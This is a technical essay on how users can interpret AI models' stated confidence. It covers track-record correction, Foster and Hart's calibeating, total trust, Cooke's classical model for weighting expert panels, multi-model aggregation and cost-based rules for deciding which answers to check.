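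In one of Neth's cases, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. If she sees heads, the chance of another heads is two thirds, and a small bet on heads (win $1 or lose $1) is worth a third of a dollar on average. But she might overrate this evidence and take a bigger bet (win $2 or lose $10), which loses $2 on average. If Ann thinks the chance of this mistake is more than one in seven, she should bet without watching, or not bet at all.

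The same calculation applies to the model that states 99% and 90%. At a loss of 4 points per wrong answer, a user who looks at the stated confidence and weights it by the track record gains 20 points over the 100 answers, while one who looks but slips into taking it at face value loses 20. Ignoring confidence gives 0, so looking is a bad idea for anyone who expects to slip more than half the time. At a loss of 10 points, weighting by the record gains nothing over ignoring confidence, and taking confidence at face value loses 52 points, so any risk of slipping is a reason not to look.

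This gives the earlier worry about persuasive confidence a firm basis. It also explains why ignoring evidence can be sensible in other settings. Neth's examples include graders who hide students' names so that earlier marks don't influence them too much. But the argument depends on how likely users are to overreact to a stated confidence, which experiments would have to measure. It also suggests that software could prevent the overreaction by replacing an inflated "99%" with "85%" before the user sees it.

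Good's theorem also doesn't settle whether a developer should display a confidence figure. As Neth notes, Good wrote in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should see the evidence. A developer might be right to hide the figure from users who would misread it, even if every user would be right to want to see it.

### Why calibration alone can be faked

If a developer publishes figures showing that a model is well calibrated, users could take its confidence at face value without keeping a record, but that confidence may still not help them decide which answers to believe. The flat model described earlier was perfectly calibrated, yet it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

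A forecaster who knows how often it rains could do the same with the weather. The 1998 theorem mentioned earlier shows that the forecaster doesn't need even that knowledge, or any weather measurements, as long as they learn each day's outcome afterwards. The forecaster looks for a forecast that matches its own record, such as 30% if it has rained on 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%. If no number on the scale matches, there will be two neighbouring numbers, one whose record is too high and one whose record is too low, and the forecaster picks between them at random. Over time the errors cancel.

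A forecaster with no knowledge can't fake the ability to separate rainy days from dry days, so Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score as the test of expertise.

### Calibeating

Correcting the labels on the piles is easy in hindsight. The figure of 0.150 in the example comes from applying the record to the same 100 answers that produced it, which no user can do in advance. Foster and Hart ask how much of the improvement is available to someone who corrects each forecast as it arrives, using only what has happened so far. Beating a forecaster's Brier score by the full amount of its calibration error is what they call "calibeating", and their simplest method takes four steps:

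1. Keep a separate tally for each level of confidence that the model states.
2. When the model states a level, look up the share of earlier answers at that level that were right, and use that share as the probability.
3. If the model has never stated that level before, use any number, such as 50%.
4. Once the outcome is known, add it to the tally.

If nine of a model's first ten answers stated with 95% confidence were right, the user treats the next such answer as 90% likely to be right. If that answer turns out wrong, the record drops to nine of eleven, and the user treats the following one as 82% likely to be right.

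Foster and Hart prove that after *t* answers at *K* different levels, the user's Brier score will satisfy

user's score ≤ (model's score − model's calibration error) + *K*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*

The part in brackets is 0.150 in the example, whether the model states 95% and 60% or 99% and 90%. The last term is the extra error from learning as one goes, and it shrinks towards zero. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, so the bound holds for any sequence of answers and confidence levels, even one an adversary chose to defeat the method. Because sorting answers into piles never raises the score the best labels can achieve, the same bound applies to the comparison with ignoring confidence. In the long run, a user who follows these steps will do no worse than one who knew the model's overall accuracy from the start.

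The last term can take many answers to become small, though. With two levels, it is 0.112 after 100 answers, far more than the 0.032 by which using the record reduces error compared with ignoring confidence. After 10,000 answers, it is 0.002. Foster and Hart reduce the term to a quarter of its size by adding one imaginary, half-right answer to each tally, and prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks at a faster rate.

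These are worst cases, and the loss is usually much smaller. If the 100 answers arrive in random order and each tally starts at 50%, the basic method scores about 0.170 on average. A user who ignores confidence and learns the model's accuracy in the same way scores about 0.194. Taking "95%" and "60%" at face value scores 0.166, which is still slightly better than the basic method. After 200 answers in the same proportions, the basic method averages about 0.161 and does better than taking the stated confidence at face value.

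The method also partly addresses the earlier objection that an update can make a record worthless. In that example, answers at "95%" were right 90% of the time before the update and 70% after it. If the user keeps the tally going, its figure will fall, reaching 80% once it includes as many answers at "95%" from after the update as from before. This is slow, so a user who knows about the update may do better to start a new tally.

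The confidence levels don't have to be numbers. Foster and Hart's proof works even if the forecast is "a nice day", so a user could keep tallies for phrases such as "almost certain", or for combinations such as "95%, on a medical question". The proof also covers combinations of several models' confidence levels. In an addendum to the paper, Foster and Hart show that this gives a stronger guarantee than matching the best single forecaster or the best fixed weighted average of them. But every combination needs its own tally, so three models with ten confidence levels each would need 1,000. If a model never stated the same figure twice, the user would have no earlier results to consult.

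The method also requires knowing whether each answer was right, which is the hardest part for most users. A second problem is that its own probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated, so a further correction might improve them. Foster and Hart offer more complicated versions that avoid this second problem, most of which involve some randomness. In March 2026 they corrected an error in an appendix about a version without randomness, which meets a weaker standard of calibration. The correction doesn't affect the four steps above.

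The guarantee is for the Brier score, and a user may care about something else. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025, revised June 2026) examine which results hold under other proper scoring rules. Forecasts that become calibrated by the usual measure also become calibrated under every proper score with a limit on its penalties, which excludes the logarithmic score. Calibeating doesn't always carry over, because one way of sorting answers can be better under the Brier score and worse under another. The simple running tally still works for any proper score in which a small change in probability makes at most a proportionally small difference to the penalty.

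This matters because every decision amounts to a scoring rule. If a user acts only above 80%, the penalty for a probability is the loss from the resulting action, and the rule is proper because the true probability leads to the best action. But the loss jumps as the probability crosses 80%, so the simple method's guarantee doesn't cover a single all-or-nothing decision. A tally that hovers around 80% could repeatedly fall on the wrong side of that threshold. Foster and Hart's randomized version covers these decisions too.

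### Total trust

A user who has no track record for a model might still want to know when its stated confidence is good enough to use as it stands. Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about experts. The traditional standard, called Reflection, is to take the expert's probability at face value, so if you learn that the expert is 95% sure, you become 95% sure. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that this demands too much because it can't apply to "modest" experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions deserve deference.

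*Deference Done Better* (2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means expecting to do at least as well, in any decision you might face, by using the expert's probabilities as by using your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. Under total trust, if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*, and likewise for "at most". Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every proper measure of accuracy. The equivalence with accuracy also holds for a single question, but the paper only conjectures that total trust is equivalent to deferring on decisions that depend on a single question. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers the accuracy of all an expert's estimates together.

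For a model whose answers are either right or wrong, total trust means that, at every confidence level *t*, at least a share *t* of the answers with confidence *t* or higher are right, and at most a share *t* of those with confidence *t* or lower are right.

The model that states 95% and 60% fails because only 85% of its answers at 95% or above are right. Yet taking its stated confidence at face value gives a better Brier score than ignoring it. Dorst and colleagues warn that a better expected Brier score alone isn't enough to justify deference, and the table above shows why. If each wrong answer loses 10 points, a user who lets this model decide on their behalf loses 52 points, while one who ignores its confidence loses nothing.

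If the model had instead stated 80% and 50% on the same two piles, it would still be miscalibrated, since the true figures are 85% and 40%, but it would pass. Of the answers at 80% or above, 85% are right, and of all the answers, which are at 50% or above, 76% are right. The checks in the other direction also pass. This happens because each stated number lies between the overall accuracy of 76% and the true figure for its pile. A user who adopts 80% and 50% is therefore closer to the truth on both piles than one who assumes 76% throughout, and will do at least as well on every decision. With two confidence levels, a model can safely understate the difference between its good and bad answers, but not exaggerate it.

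A source that uses more levels of confidence can be overconfident at one of them and still be worth deferring to. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who gives a statement a probability of 100% in a quarter of cases, and is always right. In another quarter the expert says 0%, and the statement is never true. In the remaining half the expert says 60%, which is too high because the statement is true only half the time. But two thirds of the statements given 60% or more are true, as are one third of those given 60% or less. Someone who would otherwise say 50% every time should let this expert decide. Their Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.13, and using the expert's track record to correct the 60% to 50% would lower it only a little further, to 0.125.

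A source that fails these checks may still be worth listening to. Dorst and colleagues also describe an "anti-expert" who, faced with two possibilities, always gives 80% to the false one. Adopting the anti-expert's probabilities scores 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time, so nobody should let this person make decisions for them. But someone who has kept a record of the anti-expert's answers can get every question right by choosing the possibility the anti-expert thinks is less likely.

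## How expert panels are weighted by past performance

Analysts have tracked the accuracy of human experts for decades, and have debated for nearly as long how much these records help. Much of the debate concerns the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It combines several experts' forecasts into one, giving more weight to experts whose earlier probabilities were more accurate. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcano on Montserrat.

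### From seed questions to weights

The analyst begins by asking the experts seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning in the United States, which asked experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200.

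Each expert replies with three numbers, called quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance for the second and a 95% chance for the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the results fit that pattern. The formulas appear in *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, an appendix to a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie. Suppose there are *N* seed questions, and a bin that should hold a share *p* of the true answers actually holds a share *s*. The analyst calculates

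*T* = 2*N* × sum over bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

*T* is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by luck. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, *T* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the analyst can work out the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly. That chance, a p-value, is the expert's statistical accuracy. A score near 0 means that a calibrated expert would rarely do this badly by luck.

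An expert could score well on this measure with quantiles so far apart that they are useless, so there is a second score for information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If a bin with probability *p* covers a share *r* of that range,

information = average over questions of the sum over bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

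Narrower quantiles give a higher score, whether or not they catch the truth.

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, but drops to zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst treats the combined forecast as one more expert, scores it on the same seed questions, and keeps the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of statistical accuracy and information. The score also needs a cut-off to be proper in the long run.

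Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their quantiles would be a mistake. If one expert is nearly sure that a number is between 0 and 1, and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the quantiles produces near-certainty that it is between 5 and 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose a cautious expert and a bold expert each answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each expert gives the same quantiles for every question and that the range is always 0 to 100.

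| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 25, 50, 75 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 72% | 28% |

The bold expert's 90% intervals contained only six of the ten answers. Their narrowness triples the information score, but that doesn't make up for the poor statistical accuracy. Suppose a new question is whether a value is above 60. The cautious expert's quantiles imply a 32% chance, and the bold expert's imply 5%. The combined forecast is 25% with performance weights and 18.5% with equal weights.

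Any cut-off above 0.10 would remove the bold expert. Cut-offs often exclude experts in practice. In the Lake Erie study, eleven experts answered up to 15 seed questions each, and one received all the weight. That expert had the highest statistical accuracy (0.76), although two others had slightly higher products of accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy usually determines the weights because it varies much more than information. In that panel, it ranged from about 0.000002 to 0.76, while the highest information score was less than three times the lowest.

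### Do the weights help on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This shows that experts need checking, but not that weighting them by their scores will improve a forecast.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined those 33 studies, which clients had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, and their combined score (statistical accuracy times information) was 3.4 times as high on average. But the comparison used the same questions that were used to set the performance weights, with a cut-off chosen to maximise the combined score.

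Testing the weights properly requires questions that weren't used to set them. The answers to clients' own questions rarely become known in time, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

Robert Clemen published the first such test in 2008. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would still occur about one time in five. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) tested a larger set of studies, also leaving out one question at a time. The classical model's score dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly outperformed equal weights. Lin and Cheng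 still thought seed questions might help to identify better experts, but doubted that the benefit justified the effort of writing them.

Cooke's main reply is that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the forecast for the missing toss is 68% heads. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test always gives more weight to whichever expert was wrong about the missing question. Over ten tosses,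 this makes the performance-weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than an equally weighted one, measured by the probability each gives to what happened.

The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness. A user with a record of nine tosses would have the same tilted weights. If ten new tosses came up five heads and five tails, the 68% forecast would give that outcome about half the probability that an even forecast gives it. This penalty for reading too much into a short record is much smaller than a factor of a hundred.

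*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 tries. Colson and Cooke set the weights using each possible 80% of the seed questions and averaged the results. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, though their average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

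These wins came from higher information scores. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted forecasts were much narrower than the equal-weight ones but had lower statistical accuracy on new questions (0.43 against 0.54). A calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither figure is bad. But with ten seed questions, each test has only two questions left for detecting overconfidence, while the information score rises as forecasts get narrower, whether or not they are right.

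Performance weighting has better support on a measure that doesn't reward narrowness. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 62 studies, with 75 million predictions from different splits of the seed questions. The median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of them. The predictions overlap heavily, so the evidence is much weaker than 75 million independent tests would be, but it suggests that past scores help to find people who know more.

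Using experts' stated uncertainty reduced errors even when the experts were weighted equally. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate for the seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equal-weight average of the experts' full probability distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the uncertainty rather than from weighting by past performance. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted forecasts were both close to the true value of 200.

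### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Clemen compared weighting experts equally to an index fund, which stock market gurus never seem to beat. Cooke replied that a winemaker can blend different grapes into an excellent wine, but nobody expects to improve wine by mixing bottles.

The experts seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to see what scores luck alone would produce. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. If the differences between experts were due only to luck, that should have happened in two or three studies.

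The gain from weighting can be small even when the experts differ in accuracy. Suppose two experts estimate a number, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The better expert's mean squared error is 1 and the other's is 2. A simple average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 0.75, which is lower than the better expert's. The best possible weights, two thirds and one third, reduce it only to 0.67. If the analyst ranks the experts wrongly and gives the worse one two thirds, it rises to 1. Compared with the simple average, a wrong ranking raises the error three times as much as a right one lowers it, so these weights reduce the error on average only if the ranking is right more than three quarters of the time.

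A short track record may not reliably distinguish calibrated experts from overconfident ones. Cooke simulated a calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. With five seed questions, the overconfident expert scored higher on statistical accuracy in 24% of cases. With ten, this fell to 14%, though milder overconfidence is harder to detect.

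In real studies, experts' weights can also depend heavily on individual questions. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, an expert's weight could range from 41% to 100% depending on which one of the 23 seed questions was left out. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, analysts could set the weights using any 13 of the 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues found that seven of the 20 experts each got all the weight with some sets of 13 questions and none with others.

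Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't have to be estimated. They fall furthest behind performance weights when the panel includes a statistically accurate expert. In Colson and Cooke's tests, performance weights had an average advantage of 1.54 in studies whose best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others.

### Seed questions that share a surprise

Ten seed questions may provide less evidence than ten independent ones would if their answers are related. One study of political violence asked experts for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If attacks surged worldwide that year, a well-calibrated expert could be too low on all eight, and the classical model would treat these as eight independent errors even though they had the same cause.

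*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) proposes a correction that estimates how strongly the seed questions depend on one another and calculates how many independent questions would provide the same evidence. In its simplest form, the correction replaces *N* in the formula for *T* with that smaller number. If the ten questions in the two-expert example were equivalent to only five independent ones, the cautious expert's statistical accuracy would rise from 0.83 to 0.93, and the bold expert's from 0.10 to 0.37. The bold expert's weight would double to 56%, because the evidence of overconfidence would be weaker and the information score would count for more.

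Related questions can make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In the most extreme simulation, with 100 strongly related questions, the usual score fell below 0.05 for 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the expected 5%. The correction cut this to about 9%. Adding more related questions helps only up to a point. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25 in what the expert fails to foresee, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

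In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 21, 18 and 20 seed questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions are related. For the first study, other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15. The data can't show which assumptions are right, because a surprise that affects several related questions looks the same as an expert's bias in one direction.

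The correction makes the scores fairer to individual experts, but it did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalises every expert too much, but it still penalises bad experts most. Dependence between questions also weakens the case for performance weights. If an analyst splits related questions at random, the same surprise appears in both halves, and an expert who happened to anticipate it will look good in the test too. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same half.

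### Weighting a panel of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied a simpler version of Cooke's idea to AI models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They asked each model to give a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds.

A model's weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right options on the seed questions, which equals e raised to its average log score. A model whose mean is 80% therefore gets twice the weight of one whose mean is 40%. The final forecast is the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

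Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it has no p-value, no separate information score and no cut-off. It also adds up scores for individual questions, which Cooke strongly discourages. He points out that someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, so you can't tell from the total that the coin was biased. The objection matters less if the aim is to pick right answers, since a model gets a better log score when it gives them more probability.

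The first panel had three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. The second added four models of varying quality. A third set of panels included synthetic experts, which were programs rather than language models, built to fail in particular ways, such as by answering at random or always choosing the same option. One of these panels had three real models and five synthetic experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question.

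| Method | Three strong models | Seven mixed models | Panel with corrupted experts, economics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.0 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| Equal weights | 86.0 | 83.8 | 67.4 |
| One global weight per model (log score) | 86.9 | 87.0 | 84.7 |
| Subject-level weights (accuracy) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Subject-level weights (log score) | 88.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| Best single model | 87.8 | 88.0 | not reported |

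With three strong models, the choice of method made little difference. On MMLU, an easier benchmark, all five ways of combining them scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other. With seven mixed models, subject-level log-score weights beat equal weights by four points on MMLU-Pro but only matched Claude, the best model on the panel. Using the seed questions just to pick the best model would have given a user as many right answers.

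The panel was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude. But averaging several models' probabilities tends to lower the highest ones, which can reduce confident mistakes without making the confidence more accurate. The panel's expected calibration error was higher than Claude's (0.173 against 0.144), and a user would still need a track record to interpret the panel's confidence.

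The corrupted panel is the clearest case for weighting experts by subject. A global weight gives the synthetic experts too much influence on economics because they answer well in other subjects. Subject-level weights avoid this. But the test is artificial, because the synthetic experts were so good at other subjects that they raised the panel's overall accuracy to 97.4%, from 88.0% for the three strong models alone. Real models may well have weak subjects, but their accuracy seldom differs so sharply between subjects.

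Subject-level weights also need more data. With five seed questions per subject, the seven-model panel was 85.85% accurate using subject-level weights and 86.52% accurate using global weights. With fifty, subject-level weights did better, at 87.42% compared with 86.78%.

### One model instead of a panel

If a panel has only one expert, the classical model gives that expert all the weight and leaves the stated probabilities unchanged, which amounts to taking them at face value. Colson and Cooke stress that the method does not adjust experts' judgments, whereas weighting an AI model's stated confidence by its track record means adjusting it.

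The two approaches can lead to opposite judgments of the same forecaster. Cooke compares two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second has the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17). Cooke considers this a flaw in such scores, because the second person's probabilities are very inaccurate. The classical model would give this person almost no weight. But someone who knew this person's track record could turn the forecasts into perfect ones by reading everything below 50% as "no rain" and everything above as "rain".

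Splitting a small track record by subject can backfire with a single model too, and related questions still provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, if a tax rule has changed since the model was trained, twenty questions that depend on that rule mostly test whether the model knows about the change.

When several models agree on an answer, shared mistakes again make their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. But if they are both wrong on 12% of questions, they are both right on 72%, and an answer they agree on is right only 86% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is right 80% of the time, the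 same as an answer from one model alone.

A majority vote also fails when experts share the same errors. If the five corrupted experts had always chosen the same wrong answer in economics, they would have outvoted the three real models every time. Weighting by past performance doesn't solve this, because each model's weight depends on its own score, not on whether its errors match another model's. Two copies of one model would each get full weight, and their shared mistakes would count twice.

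A user can measure the reliability of agreement between models by separately tracking how often they are right when they agree. If two models have agreed on 50 seed questions and were right on 43 of them, their shared answer to a new question has about an 86% chance of being right, however good each model's own record is.

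## Rules between ignoring and weighting

A user who lacks the records or patience to weight a model's stated confidence by its track record can still use that confidence in simpler ways. One rule is to heed expressions of doubt but ignore claims of certainty. Another is to use confidence only to choose which answers to check. A user might also defer to a model in a field where someone has tested it, though this leaves open whether accepting its answers means accepting its stated confidence too.

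### Heeding doubt and disregarding certainty

Trent Cash advises users to ask chatbots how sure they are, because low confidence is useful as a warning. He told Carnegie Mellon University that it is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. He did not claim that high confidence is a sign of a reliable answer.

The 100-answer record used earlier shows why this can make sense. Its 80 answers at "95%" were right 9 points more often than the overall 76%, and its 20 answers at "60%" were right 36 points less often. Weighted by the number of answers, these differences must cancel out (80 × 9 = 20 × 36), so the rarer low confidence is, the more it changes the probability that an answer is right, compared with high confidence.

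Suppose a user gives doubtful answers their recorded accuracy of 40% and all other answers the overall 76%. This user's Brier score is 0.156, compared with 0.182 for ignoring confidence and 0.150 for using the whole record. The rule keeps 80% of the possible improvement, which is also the share of answers with high confidence. That is no coincidence. Let *h* be the share of answers at the higher of two confidence levels, and *D* the difference in accuracy between the levels. Then

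gain from using the whole record = *h*(1 − *h*)*D*²
gain from heeding only doubt = *h*²(1 − *h*)*D*²

The second is *h* times the first. If a model claims near certainty on 95% of its answers, ignoring those claims loses only 5% of the gain.

Many models cluster near the top of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three favourite numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%, so a stated 100 was almost no help in telling which answers were right. Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If all the answers were pooled, the figures would limit AUROC to about 0.57. Dai and Wang averaged results over three tests, which may explain some of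 the discrepancy.

The rule doesn't help if a model never expresses doubt. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven small models, and two of them gave no low-confidence answers across more than 500 questions.

Models also rarely volunteer doubts. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, and noted which answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, so a hedge is worth heeding. But only about one in six answers was hedged, and three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would miss most of the mistakes.

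The rule is also slightly inconsistent. Someone who lowers 20 answers to 40% and leaves the other 80 at 76% expects about 69 right answers out of 100, although the record shows 76. The rule underestimates the high-confidence answers, which are right 85% of the time in the whole record. A user who needs an 80% chance of being right before acting would therefore never act under this rule, but would act on the high-confidence answers if they used the whole record.

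### Choosing what to check

Suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* if the user accepts it, that a check costs *C*, and that a check always finds and corrects the error. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The user should therefore check when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is below 1 − *C*/*L*. Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when to take precautions. Roulston applies it to the boy who cried wolf. The villagers lose some work each time they run to the hills and part of the flock each time they wrongly stay at home, so the boy should call them only if the chance of a wolf exceeds the ratio of the first cost to the second.

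Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a check costs 20. A user who ignores confidence expects to lose 24 by accepting an answer, so they check every answer at 20 each. A user who knows the model's track record expects to lose 15 by accepting an answer stated at "95%" confidence and 60 by accepting one stated at "60%". Accepting the first kind and checking the second costs an average of 16 per answer.

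The table gives the average cost per answer for other losses, with each check still costing 20. The last column is for a user who takes confidence at face value when the model states "99%" and "90%" on the same two groups.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Ignoring confidence | With the record | Face value, "99%" and "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.2 (checks none) | 7.2 (checks none) | 7.2 (checks none) |
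| 80 | 19.2 (checks none) | 13.6 (checks 20%) | 19.2 (checks none) |
| 100 | 20 (checks all) | 16 (checks 20%) | 24 (checks none) |
| 1,000 | 20 (checks all) | 20 (checks all) | 124 (checks 20%) |

When a wrong answer means a loss of 1,000, even an answer with an 85% chance of being right needs checking, so stated confidence is of no use to a user who has the model's track record. It can still do great harm to a user who takes it at face value. If checking is cheap, users should check the answers to important questions whatever confidence the model states, although people are often told to ask about confidence on such questions. At this loss, skipping the check would make sense only if the answer had more than a 98% chance of being right. By a formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a user would need 149 checked answers at the same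 confidence level, all correct, to be 95% sure that the error rate at that level is no more than 2%.

This applies to high stakes only when a check costs little compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 and paying a lawyer to check costs 200, the ratio is the same as in the example with 100 and 20, so confidence is useful again.

Stated confidence is also useful when the user can't check everything. If there is time to check only 20 of the 100 answers, 20 chosen at random would contain about 5 of the 24 mistakes, while the 20 answers stated at 60% confidence contain 12. At a loss of 1,000 per mistake, choosing by confidence saves about 7,200 more than choosing at random. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the probability of a mistake, the harm it would do, the cost of reviewing it and whether a reviewer could do anything about it.

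*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* extends the rule to imperfect checks, where the reviewer leaves a share *r* of the reviewed answers wrong. The user should then check only when *p* is below 1 − *r* − *C*/*L*. If *r* is 16%, checking answers with a stated confidence of 95% makes them worse on average, however high the stakes, because only 15% of them were wrong to begin with. But the formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to leave any answer wrong, and a careful reviewer who changes answers only on good evidence would make fewer right answers wrong.

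Users can also vary how long they spend checking each answer. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the chance of finding a mistake rises with checking time, but more and more slowly. In the paper's main example, finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses the user 600. With those figures, a user of the 100-answer record should spend about 14 minutes on each answer at "95%" and 21 on each answer at "60%". A user who ignores confidence would spend about 17 minutes on every answer and lose only about a minute per answer overall, so confidence is only slightly useful when every answer needs checking.

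Lijo's model gives another reason to be wary of claims of certainty. In it, a user who thinks mistakes are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses 7.

A user who never checks high-confidence answers won't notice if they get worse. To avoid this, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every answer below a confidence threshold and a random few above it. A mistake found in a spot check raises the threshold a lot, because there are probably several others that nobody saw. A mistake found below the threshold lowers it a little. If there are enough mistakes to learn from, the share of mistakes that escapes checking settles near a target the user has chosen, such as 10%, however poor the confidence figures are, though poor figures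 mean more checking. The method assumes that the person checking is always right.

Users have to apply these rules themselves, because models can't be relied on to do it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence barely changed. When the researchers discarded every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty, losses on a very hard exam fell sharply for all ten models listed. But all ten still did worse than if they had answered nothing, because their stated confidence was too high.

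### Deferring within a tested field

Suppose tests show that a diagnostic system reads a certain kind of scan correctly 90% of the time, and a doctor reads it correctly 70% of the time. According to a view called preemption, the doctor should let the system's verdict replace their own reasons instead of adding it to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces the main argument for this view, called the track-record argument, to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who were writing about human authorities.

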